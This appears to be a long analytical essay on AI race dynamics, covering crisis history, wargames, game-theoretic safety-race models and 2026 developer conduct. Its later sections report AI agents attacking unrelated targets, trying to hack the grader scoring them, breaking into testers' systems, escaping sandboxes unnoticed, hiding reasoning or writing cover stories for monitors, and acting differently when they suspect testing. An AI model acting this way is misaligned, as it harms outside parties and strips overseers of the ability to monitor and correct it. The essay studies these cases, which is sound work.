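Leaders might also have less time to decide. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene, or planners trust recommendations they cannot check. Rendall and colleagues add that an adversary could feed false information to the AI systems that leaders rely on. But AI might also help by sorting information and correcting human errors. Several governments have given assurances that people will remain in control of nuclear weapons, though a state that is falling behind might still be tempted to automate its launch decisions.

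Fear of a disarming strike can lead a state to attack first. Suppose a state would lose 100 if the enemy attacked first and nothing if neither side attacked. If it attacked first, it would lose 60, because some enemy weapons would survive. It should attack only if it thinks the chance that the enemy is about to strike is more than 60 percent. If AI made a first strike so effective that it reduced the loss from attacking first to 20, the threshold would fall to 20 percent. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side's alarm gives the other more reason to be alarmed.

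### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known test of how two nuclear powers behave when one suddenly fears for its security. American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba on 14 October, and President Kennedy learned of them two days later. At first he leaned towards an air strike. Because the Soviet government didn't know he had found the missiles, he could discuss his options in secret for six days, and he settled on a naval blockade.

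He had poor information. American intelligence believed there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000. Washington also did not know that they had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which could have turned an American invasion into a nuclear war on its first day.

Three incidents on 27 October could each have started a war that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. Another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. The US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to bomb an anti-aircraft site if the Soviets shot down a plane, but Kennedy held back when it happened. The next day, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In exchange,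 Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The crisis is stronger evidence for worrying about accidents than for trusting deterrence. Both leaders were afraid of nuclear war, and their forces still came close to starting one. Time helped, as did Kennedy's freedom to ignore a plan he had already approved. Massive retaliation against sabotage, which Wildeford and Delaney describe as an option, would remove some of that freedom, and an automated response would remove more. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI system built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in 1962 that the people involved avoided. But Kennedy might have learned about the short-range weapons if AI had given him better intelligence, so it would not necessarily have made the crisis worse.

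A crisis over superintelligence would probably be harder to end than the Cuban missile crisis. The missiles in Cuba were large enough for American aircraft to photograph them on the decks of departing Soviet ships. The United States could not prove in the same way that it had given up an AI model, because it might have kept a copy. It is also unclear what a country could offer in exchange for a model, as Kennedy offered to remove the American missiles in Turkey.

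### Simulated races

Researchers have played out these situations in games. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually 8 to 12 people played, in teams representing the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. On each turn, a team chose two policy moves and which AI research to fund, and it could keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator then worked out the results of all the moves together. If a team deployed the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll usually decided whether it was safe.

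In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from getting the most advanced AI. In one, China and the company Tencent jointly launched a cyberattack on Alphabet, Google's parent company. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games. When two American companies raced each other and neglected safety, China was more likely to resort to a physical attack, so the risk of losing control of AI added to the risk of war. Taiwan often came up, and players sometimes used military force over it, but it did not decide the outcome. Disrupted chip supplies slowed AI without stopping it. Often, more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Hurried agreements near the end frequently collapsed, sometimes into open conflict in the last few minutes.

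Abecassis similarly reports that in the exercises he knows, including one based on the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's programmes. This slowed progress, but he has not seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt it.

RAND has run exercises in which participants advise the president during an AI emergency. In the one that Predd and colleagues describe, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Real officials could disagree in the same way, and the most alarmed could press for action before the others agreed on what was happening. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, a simulated committee of senior security officials faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what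 was responsible, because the international response depended on it.

None of these exercises can show how likely a war is. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design the game, judged the players' moves and then wrote the study. They had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked on AI or were training to, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI. The rules also assume that radically transformative AI is possible and within reach. Unlike real governments, players know when they are on the last turn, so they can attack then without facing the consequences.

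The games are better at revealing moves and problems that planners had overlooked. The facilitators became much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI as they ran more games, but what they saw reflected their own rules as well as the players' choices. That objection applies less to RAND's finding about attribution. A player may be more reckless than a real president, but both would need to know who had attacked them before deciding what to do.

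## A model of how competition lowers caution

A race can end in disaster even if neither side attacks the other. Making an AI system safe takes time, and a developer that is afraid of losing may skip some of the work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a mathematical model of this risk. In the model, a trailing team can make the winner's AI less safe even if it never catches up.

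### Two teams

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so more caution always slows the team down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and any disaster at 0. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning safely. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The physicist Arthur Compton's enmity was below 1 even toward Nazi Germany. Katzke and Futerman recount that some of his colleagues feared an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that Compton said it would be better to "accept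 the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin of Δ. The leader picks a safety level s. The trailing team can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can undercut the leader. To get the higher score, it has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, so winning this way is worth just under s − Δ. It will undercut if

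s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

If the leader chooses a level of caution above Δ/e, its rival has a reason to undercut it. The leader has no reason to choose a lower level, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

| Margin (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

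In the second case, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the trailing team would get 0.3 by letting the leader win and almost 0.4 by undercutting it. At 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the trailing team gains nothing by undercutting. Halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure capability and safety on a common scale.

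The formula also gives the best outcome the model's rules allow. It assumes that both teams start out careful and reduce their precautions gradually. If the trailing team has already dropped all its precautions, the leader can maintain a safety level of only Δ, however low enmity is. In the second case, the chance of disaster would then be 80 percent rather than 60.

### More teams and more information

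For races with more teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Total safety lowers a team's score by 1 point, so µ shows how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is close to 0, almost any team can win by being reckless, and in the end nobody takes precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's victory, so the cut raises its expected payoff by seε/µ. But the cut also makes its own victory less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when the safety level s is µ/(en), capped at 1. Going from two teams to four can therefore halve the safety level.

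For µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, which is one argument for merging AI projects. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

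Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that everyone in their model is safest when nobody knows who is ahead. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut its precautions.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues, whose model always gives victory to the highest score, however small the difference. In the newer model, a small lead can bring only a somewhat better chance of victory, and open information is on balance less risky than private information unless small leads are highly decisive, as in the older model. When states learn each other's strength, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and drastically reduce safety. Races are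 usually more dangerous the more a small lead matters. A state that keeps its progress secret may also make its rival more reckless, because the rival may overestimate that progress and put too much into capability and too little into safety.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader depends on the state that is behind, whereas the older model implies that a close race is always more dangerous. In the newer model, states learn more about a technology over time and can wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, that state holds back unless it catches up, so a close race is riskier. But a capable trailing state that dreads losing may gamble on a system it barely understands, because that is its only chance to win. If it catches up, it can match its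 earlier performance more safely, and the danger falls.

If China were a few months behind and expected defeat to mean subjugation, it would fit the description of a capable and frustrated rival. American export controls could then make it more reckless by widening the gap a little, or make it give up by widening the gap a lot. Policymakers cannot learn from the model how wide the gap would have to be for China to give up rather than become more reckless.

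Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state refuses to deploy a weapon with a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. If researchers cut that chance to 15 percent and the state then deploys the weapon, the risk rises from 0 to 15 percent. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who might have deployed the weapon anyway.

### Three kinds of race

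*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the decision to two options, careful or fast, for each of two countries. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one is careful, it comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either goes fast, each country's payoff falls by c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

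Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The first two columns of payoffs below differ only in c. The third uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers, put in the same order, and the last describes a race in which any country that goes fast loses control of its AI. Each pair lists country 1's payoff first.

| Choices | c = 1 | c = 3 | Katzke and Futerman | Going fast means losing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 10, 10 | 6, 6 |
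| Only country 1 careful | 3, 7 | 1, 5 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Only country 2 careful | 7, 3 | 5, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both fast | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

When c is 1, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game as mutual sabotage. A country that goes fast gets 7 instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 5 instead of 3 against a fast one. So both countries go fast and get 5, although each would get 6 if both were careful.

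When c is 3, each country does best by copying the other. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because both countries would hold back if each trusted the other to do the same. In the last column, going fast never helps, even against a rival already racing.

A simple rule connects the first two columns. Going fast raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, for a gain of G = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 in the example. If G is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If G is smaller, a country should be careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above G/c. This threshold is 67 percent when c is 3 and 10 percent when c is 20. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers it is 11 percent, which helps explain why they think even imperfect inspections could keep the peace.

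Leaders' beliefs about the risk therefore determine which game they are in. Suppose each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If leaders think racing adds 1 percentage point to the chance of one, c is 1 and they should race. If they think it adds 3 points, they should hold back only if they are fairly confident that their rival will too, whereas at 20 points they need very little confidence.

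G also shrinks when leaders expect to gain less by being first. If they expect any winner to lose control, they see no prize in winning, and even a selfish government would rather not race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

A high risk does not necessarily stop a race that has already begun. Once one country goes fast, both lose c whatever the other does, so c no longer affects the other's choice. Going fast is still better by 2, whether c is 3 or 300. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the fear of coming second similarly makes players race however large the shared catastrophe is. Both results depend on the winner benefiting from having built AI first, which it would not if AI killed everyone.

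Katzke and Futerman show how American leaders might decide whether to build a superintelligence. Suppose the leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of it if they build one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they think Chinese dominance would be at least as bad as a loss of control, they will go ahead. They would hold back only if they put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

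Advocates of racing often argue this way. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises their view as the belief that if "we" do not build AGI, "they" will. *Against racing to AGI* finds that the case for racing rests on four assumptions, including that somebody else is racing or soon will be. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a country should race even if its rival is not racing. People who would race only because China is racing are describing a trust dilemma, in which evidence of Chinese restraint should change their minds. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold.

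### Whether rivals could stop together

Some heads of AI companies also talk as if they were in a trust dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but repeated his doubts about enforcement. Executives risk little by giving such answers as long as nobody expects a pause.

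The economists Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why stopping together is so hard. In their model, two firms keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. Every step by the leader risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where continuing would not be worth the risk even if the rival stood still. A monopolist would also continue for a while, because some progress is worth some risk. So competition can make firms go too far without necessarily ending in disaster.

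That changes if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, a firm that stops gets no timely response, and both may race on until disaster is certain. Both also race to disaster if each thinks the other is very likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, even if neither is one. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or never.

Faster detection does not always help. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself, and the rival may do the same. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore remove a chance of stopping early, though improving it further restores that chance. Inspectors who took months to confirm that a data centre had stopped training a model might be too slow if AI was advancing as fast as people who predict an intelligence explosion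 expect.

### Prizes, shared disasters and unknown risks

Most of these models have one big winner. If the country in second place can copy the winner cheaply, it may do nearly as well, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it could even do better. Moving fast would then bring little or no advantage. The short American lead and the spread of open-weight models make this plausible for ordinary AI, but it is less plausible for a superintelligence that could stop everyone else from building one.

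If there is no single winner, however, the danger continues after the first team finishes. A careful leader might build a safe system, and a careless rival might then release a dangerous one. Rendall and colleagues call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer decides for everyone. If five developers each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one released it would be 41 percent.

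The models also differ in whom a disaster harms. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts all teams equally. In another race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls on the developer that ignored safety, so rivals have less reason to rush ahead of a careless competitor. That model fits a faulty product that ruins its maker, but not a misaligned superintelligence, which would hurt everyone.

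The assumption that teams know the risk is the hardest to defend. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Physicists later found his calculations flawed, though some worry remained until the first test in 1945, as Stafford and colleagues recount. AI developers have no comparable calculation to check, and they disagree about whether there is much to worry about. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

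In the two-country example, one optimistic government is enough to start a race. Suppose American leaders believe that c is 1 and Chinese leaders believe that it is 3. The Americans will go fast whatever China does. The Chinese would prefer both countries to be careful, but if they know what the Americans believe, they will go fast too. Persuading only one government of the danger is therefore not enough to prevent a race, and a false belief that the problem is nearly solved can do as much damage as hostility.

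### When safety does not slow a team down

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every precaution slows a team down. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that AGI is easier and faster to develop if nobody worries about its safety. But some safety work makes AI more useful. For example, customers do not want a programming assistant that rigs its tests. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. This method grew partly out of safety research, and it makes chatbots better at following instructions. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the Armstrong model, similarly argued that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world.

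A small change to the model shows how much this could help. Suppose that in the first case above, with a margin of 0.2 and e = 1, the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow a team down. Both teams will then take those precautions. The leader can use its margin to add another 0.2, which brings its safety level to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 50 percent.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that carelessness can also slow a developer down, because small accidents might cause a public backlash. In a longer version of their model, AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, and countries profit from ordinary AI in the meantime. Careful development can then be stable even in the prisoner's dilemma with c = 1, if it is more profitable along the way. Being careful has to earn only about 0.11 more per round than going fast if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round,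 but 1 more if the chance is 50 percent. The same extra profit is therefore less likely to be enough to keep countries careful as AGI gets closer.

These benefits come mostly from the kinds of safety that users can see. Customers notice when a program fails, and they may pay more for one that works. They cannot see whether a model has hidden goals that it would pursue only if it had much more power. If a company spent six months looking for such goals before deploying a model, the search might not produce anything it could sell, and its competitors would gain six months on it.

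## How AI developers have behaved under competition

A company in a race might skip a long search for hidden goals in its models because its customers would never notice. The danger depends on how often models pursue goals their developers did not intend and how easily developers can detect it. Evidence on both points grew quickly in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked real targets that nobody had told them to attack.

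### Agents that left their test environments

At the end of 2025, the evidence was fairly reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had found that some models could deliberately underperform on a test when prompted to. It had no evidence that they did this spontaneously or tried to copy themselves, according to the law firm CMS's summary of the findings, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

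The best-known incident of 2026 was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Drawing on METR's investigation, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

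The agents' attempt on the grader is the strongest evidence of their goals. It suggests they were pursuing a high score rather than the work the score was supposed to measure. A programming assistant that rigs the tests on its code has the same fault, but these agents also broke into other companies' systems. Their readiness to sacrifice themselves is some evidence against a drive for individual survival. Nothing in Amodei's account suggests they had any goal beyond the test, such as lasting power over people.

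They could still do great harm without aiming to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess by a competitor of OpenAI, though he adds that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in AISI's own testing. In a small number of runs, agents being tested for hacking ability went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began to monitor runs as they happened, and by the start of October it could resume most of its work. This incident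 is weaker evidence about the agents' goals than the attack on Hugging Face. AISI was testing how well the agents could attack, so the agents may have misjudged who was a legitimate target rather than ignored a limit they understood.

In another test, AISI had mistakenly set a task that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and even used an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. An alarm went off, and the model did no damage. A developer can therefore provoke this behaviour by accident if it sets a task with no honest solution. AISI presents the case as especially stark, so it is a poor guide to how models usually behave.

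All three incidents happened during tests, and the two at AISI occurred in hacking tests, where models have tools and instructions that ordinary users would not give them, so they do not show how often agents misbehave in everyday work. They are strong evidence of one kind of misalignment, the reckless pursuit of a result, but much weaker evidence of the kind that worries Barnett and Scher most, in which a system hides a lasting goal until it is powerful enough to pursue it. A model that hid its goals well would leave few traces, however, so the lack of evidence is reassuring only to the extent that researchers' methods could detect such a goal.

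### Whether developers can still catch them

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked how well this works in AISI's tests of new models. They found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's summary of the research, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states that "alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

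One reason is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without showing any working, while the best of the models tested earlier had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

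AISI also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

The 45 percent figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64 percent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps. Since the models were following instructions, the test measured their ability to escape, not whether they would try without being told to. Still, a model that did try on its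 own would now be more likely to succeed.

Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test. According to Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on how the model performed in testing, the model showed signs of recognising a test in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. AISI's 2026 report likewise found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are monitored. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1 percent of them, half the real rate.

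Some safeguards have improved. Testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules but several hours for the next model, roughly 40 times as long, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). Every system still had some weakness. These safeguards guard against misuse by users, so progress on them does little to show that a model's own goals are the intended ones. AISI thinks monitoring remains useful but sees no sign that the decline in its usefulness will reverse without further work.

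### Promises that depend on competitors

Checking a model for rare or hidden faults takes time, and takes longer as models get better at hiding them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that specifies the protections a model needs at each level of danger. In 2025, all three frameworks made some of those protections depend on what competitors did.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic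 would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said more generally that whether the company adopted its own measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

These clauses make some sense for misuse. A terrorist who can already get help from one company's model gains little from a second, so withholding the second prevents little harm. The reasoning is much weaker for misalignment, because every additional system adds another chance of disaster. The clauses also give each company a reason to relax its precautions as soon as the least careful one does, much as the leader in the Armstrong model has to drop some precautions when a reckless rival gets close.

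Anthropic changed its policy further in February 2026. Time magazine reported that the company had dropped its promise, made in 2023, not to train more powerful models unless it could ensure in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic now committed to delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that there was a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. This is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety promise because of competition, and it is striking because Anthropic has made caution a large part of its reputation. The change doesn't prove that any model Anthropic released was less safe as a result.

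Companies have also cut the time they give to testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model, o3, while testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is a fair answer for tests that a computer can run and score, but one person who worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

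Rare faults take many test runs to find. If a model attacks an outside target in one run out of a thousand, 500 runs have about a 39 percent chance of showing the attack at least once, and 3,000 runs have about a 95 percent chance. Automation makes it easier to do more runs, but someone still has to design realistic tests and work out why a model failed.

### Doubts inside the companies

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI do not think their companies can release their newest models safely. The report cites more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. According to these sources, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests have shown the unreleased models to be difficult, if not impossible, to contain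 or control. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

The sources blame part of the problem on reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress. It rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model finds more ways to earn the reward by cheating. The OpenAI agents' attempt on their grader is consistent with this. The sources also say that some internal models hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the monitors. That would be worse than anything in AISI's published results, where models left things out because testers told them to.

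Several employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and others said executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were. The sources are anonymous, nobody knows what share of the staff agrees with them, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But these employees have seen models that outsiders have not, and they would gain little by describing their own company's products as dangerous.

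In September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The report does not establish that they did so because of competition. Executives can also ignore a warning because they disagree with it or because they hear so many.

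One proposal is for developers to keep their strongest models for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse but do much less to prevent harm from misalignment. The model behind the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, and agents that help to build the next model can do damage inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding models would also do little to slow the race, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its research and then sell weaker products based on that model.

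### Signs of restraint

Developers do sometimes accept delays. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security, and said it might slow down or hold back again even if doing so hurt the company. A week later, its chief executive disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu notes that it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

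In September, Anthropic promised to give a team of outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. They can find problems that a company misses or prefers not to disclose, but they cannot make it delay a model unless the company's rules or the law give them that power.

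In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how what he calls a "race to the top" works in hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He admits that when Anthropic is ahead, its example is more influential but the whole field also speeds up.

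Altman's quick reply on evaluators shows how competition can improve safety. It worked because the promise was public, took fairly little to keep and was easy to copy. A company gets much less credit for a long search for hidden goals in its models. Restraint is also easier for a company that is doing well. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when it called for everyone to slow down. Its restraint will only really be tested when it has a finished model to hold back and a rival is about to release a better one.

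### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. His main reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and the growing speed at which AI was helping to build its successors. He did not ask companies to stop training, but to take enough time to make their models safe and to have outside evaluators confirm that they had done so. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because current models were finally capable enough to reveal what might go wrong.

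The embedded evaluators were the first of three steps. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI could advance without checks. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

Rivals responded quickly. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a message in which Altman replied that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind had also agreed by that evening. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that the others use, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier. The public agreements committed nobody to a particular delay, but they went further than Hassabis and Amodei had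 in January, when they said only what they would do if everyone else paused.

President Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. He said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things he said would not happen (MPR News, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, wrote that Congress was divided and seemed unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious accident.

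On 29 September, at Trump's request, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that he called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord mentions possible future laws but leaves the companies to police themselves, and Basu describes it as a formal version of self-regulation. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

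In November, Amodei proposed such laws, though he still opposed a pause. The laws would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, admit embedded evaluators and pace their development. They would also limit how far AI could improve itself without people.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with his plan. Karpf accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the companies regulate themselves. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thinks the plan does not go nearly far enough. He expects that making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China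 refused, he would restart development, but as slowly as possible without losing.

### American rivals and Chinese rivals

The companies' conduct suggests that most of the pressure on them comes from other American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to the same customers, compete for the same researchers and need enormous sums from investors. Amodei writes of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". The employees who spoke to Axios worried about profits, and Karpf describes a contest for market share and investors' cash. OpenAI's shortened tests and Anthropic's weaker promise are also consistent with pressure from American rivals, although the clauses in the safety frameworks would also cover competition from a Chinese company.

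Chinese competition has affected the companies as well. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This shows that a Chinese model influenced an American company's timetable, but not that OpenAI did less testing. The pressure has probably grown since then. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

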